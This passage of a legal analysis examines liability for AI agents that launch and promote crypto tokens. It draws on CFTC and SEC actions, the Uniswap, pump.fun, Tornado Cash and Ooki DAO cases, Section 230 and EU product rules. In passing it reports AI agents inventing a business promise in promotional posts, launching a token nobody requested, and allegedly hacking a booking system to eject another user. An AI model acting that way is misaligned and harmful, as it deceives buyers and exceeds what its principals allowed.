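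The bet on the café's second shop would almost certainly be a swap. If the AI agent writes it and offers it to anyone with a wallet, the CFTC could allege that the operator offered a swap to the public without a licensed exchange. It would not need to show that anyone at the company had heard of the café. The operator's position is much worse here than with the token, because the CFTC's claim does not depend on the *Howey* test.

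A similar problem arises if the user pairs a new token with a tokenized Tesla share, which is a security. An operator that sets up the pool and earns a fee on every trade takes part in securities trading, even if no one has promised anything about the new token.

### What the agencies have changed since 2025

These orders are weaker precedents than they look because no judge tested their theories and the commissioners disagreed. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the three 2023 orders (Cosgrove, 2023, *CFTC fines operators of 3 DeFi protocols for illegal derivatives trading*). In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on DeFi Enforcement Action*, Pham (2024) objected that the record against Uniswap Labs did not describe the terms of the leveraged tokens, so nobody could tell whether the CFTC had authority over them. She was later the agency's acting chairman for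 most of 2025.

The SEC has retreated further from regulating crypto. In February 2025 it dropped its own case accusing Coinbase of running an unregistered exchange and brokerage, and closed its investigation of Uniswap Labs. In June 2025 it withdrew a proposal to widen the definition of an exchange, which could have covered more decentralized trading software. Its 2026 release on tokens removed most meme coins from the securities rules.

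The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, wants to license this kind of business. In August 2026 he told staff to work with the developers of blockchain protocols on ways to offer the protocols legally, and to explore rules in case the CLARITY Act stalled, according to Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026). One option is a new type of licensed exchange that could offer leveraged trading, called a "crypto asset market". Opponents blocked the Act in the Senate the next month, which makes such rules more important, but staff were only exploring them.

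Congress has not changed the registration duties behind the old orders. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so different commissioners could still seek one in late 2031 for a launch in December 2026. Private plaintiffs don't have to follow an agency's enforcement priorities.

### The pump.fun lawsuit

Private plaintiffs have already sued a company that creates tokens on demand. Pump.fun is a website on the Solana blockchain where a user fills in a form to launch a token. Buyers pay in SOL, Solana's currency, and a formula called a bonding curve raises the price as they buy. Pump.fun's owner, Baton Corporation, takes a 1 percent fee on every trade.

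Two groups of buyers sued in January 2025. DLA Piper's *Meme coins alleged to be securities in two new class actions* (2025) reports that they argued pump.fun was itself a seller of unregistered securities, because it had promoted the tokens and solicited purchases, and alleged that it had made nearly $500 million in fees. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan combined the cases in June 2025.

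The plaintiffs' next complaint added claims under RICO, a federal racketeering statute that allows triple damages, as Wolf Popper's *Pump.fun Class Action Lawsuit Expands With Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2025) describes. The new defendants included Jito Labs, which develops software for the Solana blockchain, and organizations behind the blockchain itself. The complaint alleged that they had helped insiders and bots get their trades processed before those of ordinary buyers. The plaintiffs dropped Jito after it asked the court to dismiss the claims, according to *Crypto Developer Jito Labs Wins Dismissal of Class Action* (2025) by Skadden, which represented Jito. McMahon let the plaintiffs amend again in December 2025. The following month pump.fun defeated a request for sanctions over harassing tokens that users had created, as Law360's *Aguilar v. Baton Corporation Ltd. d/b/a Pump.Fun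 et al* records.

On 31 August 2026 McMahon dismissed the securities claims. Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the claims by then covered only two tokens, FRED and GRIFFAIN, and that McMahon found no common enterprise in either. Paying SOL into a token's bonding curve was not enough pooling by itself. The plaintiffs had also alleged that insiders bought early, drove up the price and sold before the collapse, which McMahon called "the opposite of the shared fortunes a common venture requires". Buyers' fortunes were not tied to Baton's either, because it collected its 1 percent whether they won or lost.

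She dismissed every claim against the Solana organizations and their executives, but let some racketeering claims proceed against Baton and three founders. These rest partly on public statements by one founder, Alon Cohen, which the plaintiffs say were fraudulent, and partly on an allegation that pump.fun transmitted money without registering with the Treasury. Through these claims, the plaintiffs can still seek the fees they paid and what they lost through poor execution of their trades, but not their trading losses, because they did not show a close enough causal link. The claims appear to be still pending as of December 2026.

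The ruling helps the café's operator on the securities claim. The operator, too, collected its 1.2 percent fee whether buyers made or lost money, and Judge Blumenfeld had applied the same reasoning to Caitlyn Jenner's 3 percent. The buyers could again point to the promised revenue from the shops. That counters part of McMahon's reasoning, but the operator's fortunes would still have been separate from the buyers'.

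A ruling that a token is not a security can help buyers bring a racketeering claim, because since 1995 plaintiffs have generally been unable to base such a claim on securities fraud. But the café's buyers would gain little. The trading fees totaled $20,000, so tripling them would yield at most $60,000, against losses of $360,000. The buyers would also have to prove a pattern of crimes, for which one café token is not enough, and identify someone at the company who meant to deceive.

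### Is an AI agent different from a web form?

Pump.fun's form passes on what a user types, while an AI agent has to interpret the user's request, may write its own text or choose the terms, and can refuse. Some of these differences matter more than others.

The agent's interpretation of a post probably matters least to the company's liability. Clanker's model picks out a token's name and ticker from the post, which a form could collect instead. If the model misreads the post, the operator may be liable to the user, but buyers are no worse off because the token has the wrong name.

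The agent's ability to write text matters much more. A form can publish a business plan only if a user types one in, but the café's AI agent made one up. That plan is the only thing that might turn the token into an investment, and the operator can't attribute it to a customer who didn't write it.

The choice of terms is less clear, because people who design forms choose terms too. Clanker's programmers set every token's supply at 100 billion in advance, so a lawyer could have checked it. But if a language model picks the payout and deadline for a bet on the café's second shop, the operator may never see the terms that make the contract illegal. That helps the operator against a claim that requires knowledge, but not against one for offering the contract without a licence.

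Being able to refuse doesn't by itself create a duty to refuse, since American law seldom requires anyone to prevent a stranger's wrongdoing. But it makes it harder for an operator to say there was nothing it could do. Bankr, for example, was able to cut off Grok, and a simple rule against posting plans the user hasn't approved would have prevented the café promise. According to Klungness and Rosenthal, the Federal Trade Commission expects companies to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and to take reasonable precautions.

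An operator whose AI agent launches a token without being asked cannot cite a user's request. The person who set up Aether learned of PARADOX only after the launch, but was the only one who had enabled the agent to order launches. Clanker's operators could at least say that their bot had received an instruction, even though it came from another bot.

### Does Section 230 protect the operator?

Website operators usually cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 in response to complaints about what their users post. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

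If the café owner wrote the promise and the AI agent only posted it, the operator has a good defence under Section 230 to a claim that it published a false statement. If the agent made up the promise, the defence is weak, because the information did not come from anyone else. The operator could argue that the model's training data came from other people, but a newspaper columnist also learns to write from other people's work and is still the author of the column. The operator could also argue that the owner's prompt led to the promise, but the prompt did not mention any shops.

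A service can lose Section 230 protection through the questions it asks its users. Roommates.com made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and matched them by their answers. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover those questions, because the site had contributed to the alleged discrimination, but did cover what users wrote in an open comment box. A company whose launch form asked "How will holders make money?" would run a similar risk, and one whose AI agent answered that question would have contributed even more to the content.

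No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects text that a language model writes. Recent suits against Meta might have addressed a similar question. Investors alleged that the company's AI tools had enabled fraudulent stock promotions on Facebook and Instagram, causing losses of nearly $30 million. But in July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the suits because federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. That bar probably wouldn't protect the café's operator, since the main federal statute that blocks such class actions covers securities listed on national exchanges.

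Section 230 also has limits that don't depend on who wrote the text. It doesn't affect federal criminal law, and it covers only claims about publishing. In 2019 a federal appeals court let Santa Monica penalize Airbnb and HomeAway for processing bookings of unlicensed rentals, because the city was regulating the transactions and not the listings. Launching a token, running a market and taking a cut of each trade are also transactions.

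### Can the operator contract out of liability?

Operators and their suppliers try to settle responsibility in their terms of service, often by stating that an AI agent's actions are not the company's. Coinbase has used wording to that effect for AgentKit, its toolkit for giving AI agents wallets. Coinbase has a reasonable case for such a term when someone else builds and runs the agent. When an operator runs the agent itself, the statement is false, although customers can still agree not to sue over what the agent does.

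Customers have to agree to the operator's terms first. A website can put a link to its terms beside a button and state that clicking means acceptance, and courts generally enforce terms accepted this way. A bot that replies to posts on Farcaster or X has no such button, because another company designed the page. Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025), written for a firm that invests in these businesses, suggests that the bot reply with a link to the terms, ask for agreement before doing anything, and keep a record so it only has to ask once. The bot could also prepare the transaction and send the user to the operator's own website to approve it. Either method adds a step to a service that appeals to users because it takes only one post.

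If the café owner did accept the terms, they could greatly reduce what the owner can recover from the operator. An owner who had to refund $400,000 because the operator's software invented a promise would want that money back from the operator, but a term capping the operator's liability at the fees it had earned might reduce the claim to $10,000.

Terms of use also strengthen a defence called the economic loss rule. Negligence law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so when someone has lost only money and has a contract with the defendant, many courts refuse to hear a negligence claim and leave the dispute to the contract. In *Singh v. Illusory Systems*, a user sued the developer of the Nomad Bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, after hackers took $186 million. According to Variant, the court dismissed the negligence claim because the terms of use governed the dispute.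 Under those terms, Singh used the bridge at his "sole risk" and could not recover for hacks by third parties.

Unlike Singh, the café's buyers may never have dealt with the operator or seen its terms, because they bought from a pool, perhaps through another company's website. Terms they never agreed to generally don't bind them, and even a buyer who had clicked "I agree" would keep their rights under the Securities Act. An operator's terms also can't stop the SEC or the CFTC from suing. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not bind a federal agency that had never signed it.

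But having no contract does not help the buyers in every state. Some states apply a broader version of the economic loss rule and refuse most negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money. The buyers would then need an exception, most likely negligent misrepresentation, the claim on which Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada. American courts often limit it to businesses that supply information to guide a known group of people in their transactions. Posts urging people to buy a particular token come closer to that kind of information than most things a chatbot writes.

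Each buyer would still have to prove that they had read the posts and bought because of them. The operator would argue, as Baton did successfully, that early traders who sold at the top caused the losses. Someone who bought an hour after reading about the three shops and kept the tokens has a fair answer to that argument. But most buyers in a token launch may have bought because the price was rising, and they have no such answer.

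## Are the developers of the software and the model liable?

Protocol developers wrote the smart contracts that created the café token and ran its trading pool, and the model developer trained the language model that made up the three shops. Neither knew the token existed or received any of the trading fees, but buyers may still want to sue them, because the café owner is unlikely to have $360,000 and the operator may be a small company abroad.

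No reported decision appears to hold a model developer liable for an investor's trading losses. Several American court decisions about protocol developers are the nearest guide to how a judge would approach such a claim.

### The people who sued Uniswap

Six people from three American states and Australia lost money on about 40 tokens, including Stoner Doge and Samsung Metaverse, that they bought through Uniswap between December 2020 and March 2022. They blamed two kinds of fraud. In a "rug pull", the token's creator withdraws the assets in the trading pool, leaving nothing for other holders to exchange their tokens for. In a "pump and dump", the creator secretly keeps a large stock of the token, promotes it and sells when the price peaks.

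The buyers could not identify who had created the tokens, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which had written the protocol, along with its chief executive Hayden Adams, a related foundation and three venture capital firms. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2023), Judge Katherine Polk Failla assumed for the sake of argument that the tokens were securities, but still dismissed the case.

The buyers first argued that Uniswap Labs had passed title to them, which would make it a seller under *Pinter*. Failla concluded that title stays with whoever holds the receipt for the pool's contents and never passes to the developers. Even if title did pass briefly through the software, she thought the developers' part in the sale would be too remote.

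The café token does not fit the first half of that reasoning well. If the launch worked as Clanker's did, nobody can use the receipt to withdraw anything, so buyers could argue that the protocol held title. They would probably still lose, because the second half of Failla's reasoning doesn't depend on the receipt.

The buyers also argued that Adams had solicited their purchases by posting that Uniswap was "secure" and "for many people". Failla replied that nobody would sue the New York Stock Exchange for calling itself a safe place to trade after a listed company had cheated them. The developers also had little financial interest in the trades. Each trade carried a 0.3 percent fee, which went entirely to the people who had supplied the pool's tokens. The code contained a switch that could divert a sixth of the fee, but nobody had turned the switch on. Holders of Uniswap's token voted to turn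 it on in December 2025, which gives future plaintiffs more evidence to cite.

A separate claim relied on Section 29(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which voids contracts that violate the Act. The buyers said that each smart contract was a contract with Uniswap Labs, which they accused of running an unregistered exchange. Failla distinguished Uniswap's own code from the code of the tokens. Uniswap's code applied the same formula to every pair of tokens, and people could use it lawfully to trade ether for bitcoin. The frauds were in the tokens' code, which other people had written. One token, for example, had its selling function turned off. She wrote that it "defies logic" to hold someone who drafts code like Uniswap's liable under Section 29(b) when a third party misuses the platform.

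The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025). Its order does not bind later courts, though judges may find it persuasive. The court also told Failla to consider the buyers' state-law claims, which she had dismissed without ruling on their merits.

### What happened to the state-law claims

The buyers rewrote their complaint in May 2025. CryptoSlate (2026) reports that they now alleged that more than 98 percent of the tokens traded through Uniswap's website were scams and that the company had collected over $100 million in fees from fraud. They dropped the securities claims and accused the company of helping others commit fraud, unjustly enriching itself and breaking the consumer protection laws of three states. On 2 March 2026 Failla permanently dismissed the whole complaint.

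Under New York law, liability for aiding a fraud requires actual knowledge of the fraud and substantial assistance. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* explains that Uniswap's general warnings about scams did not prove it knew about these particular tokens. Buyers' complaints did not prove it either, because the buyers sent them after losing their money. On assistance, National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) reports that Failla compared Uniswap to a bank whose customer launders money and to WhatsApp when a drug dealer uses it to arrange a sale. Doing nothing counts as assistance only if the defendant meant to help the fraud or consciously and recklessly ignored a duty to act.

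The unjust enrichment claim failed because the buyers had not alleged that the company collected any fees in the relevant period. This is consistent with the $100 million because Uniswap Labs began charging a fee on its own website only in October 2023, well after these purchases. The consumer protection claims failed partly because the company had publicly warned people about scams, and partly because the buyers traced their losses to what the tokens' creators had done.

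A protocol developer therefore faces a serious risk of liability to buyers only if it learns that a particular token is fraudulent and then helps or hides the fraud. The developers of the café's launch contracts did neither. Their defence is even stronger than Uniswap Labs's, because nobody alleges that the café token's code cheated anyone.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

The government has been harder on developers than private plaintiffs have. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that takes deposits of equal size from many people and lets each withdraw to a new address, so that observers cannot match deposits to withdrawals. People use it for privacy, and North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from using it.

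Six users challenged the ban in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute let OFAC block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest, so the case depended on whether a smart contract can be property. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that OFAC had exceeded its power (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*). The developers had permanently given up the ability to change the mixing contracts. Since nobody could control the contracts or stop anyone from using them, the court reasoned that nobody could own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

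Lawyers quickly pointed out that the ruling is narrow. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many organizations behind decentralized networks keep some control over them, and that the court's reasoning would probably not apply in those cases. The decision also concerns sanctions on code, so a person who gives up control of a program may still be liable for having released it or for a business they run around it.

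### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, is the main test of that last possibility. Federal prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. He argued that he had written lawful software that never took custody of anyone's funds. According to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering.

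In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. Despite its name, that offence covers people who transmit money they know comes from crime or is meant to promote it, as well as unlicensed businesses. Prosecutors had dropped the licensing part before trial, so the conviction depended on what Storm knew.

Prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges against Storm. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla, who is also the judge in this case, set it for 26 April 2027 while Storm's request to be acquitted despite the verdict was still pending. He faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction. The DeFi Education Fund, a lobbying group that supports him, says that he must be sentenced on it whatever happens to the other charges.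 It told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". That is an exaggeration if the conviction required proof that Storm knew he was moving criminal money, but developers can reasonably worry about how little evidence of knowledge a jury might accept.

The Justice Department had meanwhile changed its policy. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop targeting exchanges, mixers and makers of crypto wallets for what their users did. Two weeks after the Storm verdict, another senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software was truly decentralized, only automated transactions between users, and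 gave the defendant no custody or control of users' assets.

The department's request to retry Storm is consistent with its policy, because the remaining charges allege the ill intent that Galeotti made an exception for, and his promise covered only new cases. Developers still have reason not to rely heavily on either statement. Both are instructions to prosecutors, which a later administration can withdraw, and neither affects private lawsuits.

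A statute would be safer for developers. The CLARITY Act, as the House passed it, would have exempted developers who do not control customers' money from the rules on money transmitters, but it is stalled in the Senate. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill of February 2026 to protect developers from criminal prosecution. Neither bill appears to have become law. Even if developers were protected from prosecution, token buyers could still sue them.

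### Which facts made developers answerable?

Four factual questions keep coming up in these cases, and all of them can also be asked about a model developer. The table assumes that the café's operator rents its model from the company that trained it.

| | Uniswap Labs in *Risley* | Roman Storm | The café's model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the code | Could publish new versions, but not alter existing pools | Had given up control of the mixing contracts | Can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
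| Income | None alleged from the trades at issue | Alleged profit from money laundering | Ordinary charges for using the model |
| Knowledge of misuse | Knew that scams were common | Convicted of a charge that required knowledge of criminal money | Knows that models invent things, but not that the café exists |
| Continuing service | Ran a website that could hide a token | Helped to run a website | Runs the computers that produce each reply |

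What the developer knew seems to matter most. The Uniswap buyers lost because they did not show such knowledge, and prosecutors had to prove it to convict Storm. The website matters because a developer still controls it after releasing code that nobody can change. Uniswap Labs could hide a token on its site but could not remove it from the protocol. The settled cases over EtherDelta and derivatives also involved people who ran trading websites, not people who had only published code.

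The model developer looks much more exposed than Uniswap Labs when judged by its power over the model and its continuing service to customers. Someone who wrote a trading pool in 2020 may have had no contact with it since, while a company that rents out a language model computes every reply on its own machines and can cut off a customer the same day. But if the operator downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer has no more power over that copy than Tornado Cash's founders had over their mixing contracts.

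The model developer looks much like Uniswap Labs in what it knew and how it earns money. It had no warning about this token, and it earns the same from the café's posts as from any other text of the same length.

### Could the model developer be a seller or an accomplice?

The people who bought the café's tokens would have trouble proving that the model developer was a seller, because it never held them. Unlike Uniswap's code, its model wrote the posts that persuaded people to buy, but the operator set up the agent and gave it a place to publish. *Pinter* does not make people liable to buyers merely for helping with a sale, as a freelance copywriter does by drafting an advertisement for a flat fee. Buyers would have a stronger case against a developer that took a percentage of each launch.

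Criminal liability is even less likely. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that knowing about misuse and being indifferent to it is generally not enough to make someone an accomplice. It compares the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's moderation. Three of its officers were convicted at trial and two pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

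Just Security draws three questions from the comparison: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. The developer of a general-purpose model resembles FedEx on all three. A company that trained a model on successful pump-and-dump campaigns and sold it to people who launch tokens would resemble Backpage.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of civil liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies whose services the attackers' organization had used. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but its reasoning fits any supplier that offers one service to millions of customers.

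### Was the model badly made?

A buyer who cannot show that the model developer took part in the sale can still argue that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model.

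The café's buyers would have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently and that doing so would have prevented the promise. The best evidence would come from inside the developer's company. Suppose its own tests had found that the model adds made-up business plans to one promotional post in twenty, and that another week of training would have cut this to one in a thousand. Releasing the model without that training would look careless. If the developer had measured the problem, reduced it as far as anyone knew how and told its customers about the remaining risk, a court would probably find that it had taken reasonable care.

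Product liability offers two further theories. One is defective design, which applies if the maker could have avoided a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an AI agent lacked guardrails, acted on important matters without human approval, or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. Most of these complaints concern the agent, which the operator built, rather than the model inside it. The operator was also the one who could have added the obvious fix of letting the owner approve each post.

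The other theory, failure to warn, is weak here because model developers constantly warn their customers that models make things up. The buyers never saw those warnings, but courts often let the maker of a component rely on having warned the business that builds it into another product.

Whether a language model is a "product" is uncertain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of an encyclopedia they had consulted before eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also allowed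 claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

That ruling is encouraging for people who want to sue the supplier of a model as well as the company that built a service on it. However, it concerned a death, and the café's buyers lost only money. The economic loss rule, which already makes it hard for them to sue the operator for negligence, is an even greater obstacle in product liability. Product liability law developed around physical injuries and generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law, but the buyers have no contract with the model developer.

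Buyers of the café token may be able to rely on the exception for negligent misrepresentation when they sue the operator. That exception does not easily apply to the model developer, because the developer did not know that it was supplying anything to them.

The developer's distance from the sale also weakens a claim against it. After the model was trained, the operator gave instructions and decided to allow posts without approval, the owner made a request, the posts went out, and strangers did a good deal of trading before the money was lost. A defendant can remain liable despite other people's later acts if those acts were foreseeable, but each one lets the developer blame someone else.

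The developer may also point to its terms, which usually prohibit using the model for fraud. This defence is strongest when the customer set out to cheat people, because a developer that bans fraud and cuts off the customers it catches is not inviting it. The defence is weak here because the café's operator wanted a cheerful bot that promoted tokens but got one that lied, so the operator may not have used the model for a prohibited purpose. The terms also would not bind the buyers.

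### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

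These rules would help the café's buyers only if they had suffered a kind of damage the directive covers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, state that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. So someone who paid €1,000 for café tokens and can now sell them for €100 has no claim under the directive, because the tokens are undamaged and only their price has changed.

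Financial losses are recoverable if they result from damage of a listed kind. If a defective AI agent wiped the file holding a buyer's only key to a wallet, the buyer would have lost data and could argue that the loss includes the tokens they can no longer access. A buyer who became clinically depressed after the crash might try to claim for treatment and lost earnings, but not for the price of the tokens, because the depression did not cause that loss.

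The directive also allows only natural persons to claim, so a trading firm that bought the café token could not. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a volunteer who had published part of a launch protocol. Buyers in Europe with purely financial losses still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

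### Is a language model neutral code?

A model developer has a serious argument that its model played the same role in the café token as Uniswap's code did in Stoner Doge. The same model drafts school essays, insurance letters and token promotions, and the developer does not choose among them. It cannot read billions of replies, and even if it could, it would not know which cafés really planned to open three shops. The operator, however, knew what its agent was for. It wrote the instructions, connected the model to a public account and a wallet, and decided that nobody needed to check the posts. If developers had to pay whenever a customer published a falsehood, they would in effect be insuring every business that used their models, and would probably refuse to serve small or unfamiliar customers.

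But Failla protected Uniswap's developers because she thought third parties had caused the harm. The buyers had compared Uniswap to a self-driving car with a flaw that kills someone. She thought it was more like a self-driving car that a passenger takes to a bank robbery, or the payment app Venmo when someone uses it to pay for drugs. In those cases, she wrote, "third-party human intervention causes the harm, not the underlying platform". No third party made up the three shops. The owner had not mentioned them and the operator did not know about them. The buyers' comparison fits these facts rather well, because the owner is like a passenger who asked for an ordinary journey in a car that then drove through a red light.

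Uniswap's formula also gives the same answer whenever the quantities are the same, and it doesn't recommend what people should buy. A language model's behaviour comes from choices its developer made in training, including which requests it refuses and how readily it fills in missing information with something plausible. A company that trains its model to refuse to help with fraud has shown that it can influence this behaviour, even if it can't fully control it.

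The second argument describes what happened more accurately, because calling the model neutral treats an invented promise as something that merely passed through it. Yet rejecting the label does not give the buyers a claim. Even after showing that the developer's product contributed to the falsehood, they would still need a law that compensates strangers for purely financial harm. At present, the kind of loss they suffered is a bigger obstacle than any special protection for code.

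If the café owner wrote the promise and the AI agent only posted it, the neutral-code defence is as good for the model developer as it was for Uniswap Labs, because a human supplied the falsehood. If the agent launched the token without being asked, the complaint about the model is more serious, because a launch, unlike a false statement, cannot be undone. A model that takes irreversible steps nobody requested looks more like a badly designed product than a source of false information. Axios has already reported that an Australian user's agent, asked to get the user into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Each report of this kind will make it harder for developers to call such behaviour unforeseeable, although unforeseeability was never their main defence to a claim for lost money.

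The operator may be a more realistic plaintiff than the buyers. It has a contract with the model developer, so it does not have to overcome the economic loss rule, and if it had to pay $400,000 over a promise that no employee wrote, it has a strong reason to sue. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the early disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their suppliers. The result would depend on the contract. A small operator that accepted the developer's standard terms has probably agreed to check the model's output itself and to accept a low limit on what it can recover, while a large one may have negotiated for the developer to cover part of its losses.

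## Are the token holders who direct the agent liable?

Buyers may not find a company behind an AI agent. Some developers issue tokens that let holders vote on what an agent does, share its income, or both. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI agents on blockchains had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. The paper also describes a proposed standard that turns a whole agent into a single token. The owner of that token is an operator like any other, but the legal position is less familiar when hundreds of people each own a small part of an agent.

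Suppose the café's AI agent has its own token, separate from the café token, and 200 people hold equal amounts of it. They vote on the agent's instructions and spending, and they control the treasury that receives the operator's half of the trading fees, $10,000. They have never registered a company. If the posts about the three shops make the operator a seller, the buyers will argue that all 200 holders are the operator.

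### How people become partners by accident

People can form a general partnership without any paperwork. Under California's statute, which resembles those of most states, two or more people form one when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Two friends who run a market stall together are probably partners even if they never discussed it. Courts look at who has a say in running the business, who shares its profits and losses, and who contributed money, property or work. Having a say is close to essential. Sharing profits is only evidence that a partnership exists.

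Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the partnership's entire debt from any one of them. That partner must then pursue the others for their shares. If the café token's buyers were owed their full $400,000, each holder's share would be $2,000. But if the buyers could identify only one holder, that person could owe the full $400,000 despite having earned $50 in fees. If nine more holders were found and could pay, the ten would bear $40,000 each.

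California generally requires creditors to pursue the partnership's own assets first, but here those are only $10,000. People who join later are not personally liable for debts the partnership already had, but partners who sell their tokens remain liable for debts that arose before the sale. A corporation's shareholders normally risk only what they paid for their shares, and many people who buy an agent's token probably assume the same is true for them.

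### The DAO of 2016

The first large test of a DAO's legal status concerned a project called The DAO. In 2016 investors sent it ether worth about $150 million in exchange for tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. A German company, Slock.it, had written the code and chosen the "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote. That June an attacker diverted about a third of the ether.

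The SEC investigated The DAO and concluded in its July 2017 DAO Report that the tokens were investment contracts and that The DAO, as an unincorporated organization, was an issuer that should have registered them. The SEC brought no charges. According to Duane Morris' *The DAO of Liability* (2024), the SEC's position is that DAO status does not exempt anyone from registration.

The SEC did not decide in its report whether the token holders were partners, but small holders could use its reasoning to argue that they were not. The SEC thought the holders' votes gave them little control, because curators screened the proposals and the holders were too scattered and anonymous to organize. They therefore depended on other people's efforts, as investors do under *Howey*. Holders with so little control look like the people the Securities Act protects, so it would be odd to hold them liable for the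 DAO's violations.

### Ooki DAO and its founders

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, a company that ran trading software called the bZx Protocol. Anyone with a wallet could use it to take a leveraged position, such as one that rose 5% for every 1% that ether gained against a dollar-linked token. The company had no licence from the CFTC and advertised that it didn't check customers' identities. In August 2021 it handed control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders made decisions by vote. Kistner told users on a public call that regulators would find nothing to enforce because "we've given it all to the community".

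The CFTC responded with two cases on 22 September 2022. It settled the first, against the company and its founders, for $250,000. The settlement order, *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, treats the DAO after the handover as an unincorporated association of everyone who had voted their tokens. Members of a for-profit association are liable for its debts under partnership principles, so the CFTC held Bean and Kistner personally liable as voters. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, but let the CFTC treat them as true in its later proceedings.

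The second case was against Ooki DAO itself, which had no address for delivering the lawsuit. The CFTC sent the papers through the chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum, and Judge William Orrick accepted this as proper service, as Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) recounts. Four industry groups and investment firms filed briefs disputing the CFTC's view of DAOs, but nobody appeared for the defendant. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

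In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023, which meant accepting the CFTC's factual allegations as true. He held that the DAO was an association and so a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the website shut down. The order also applied to companies that provided the site's hosting or domain name, according to the *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023).

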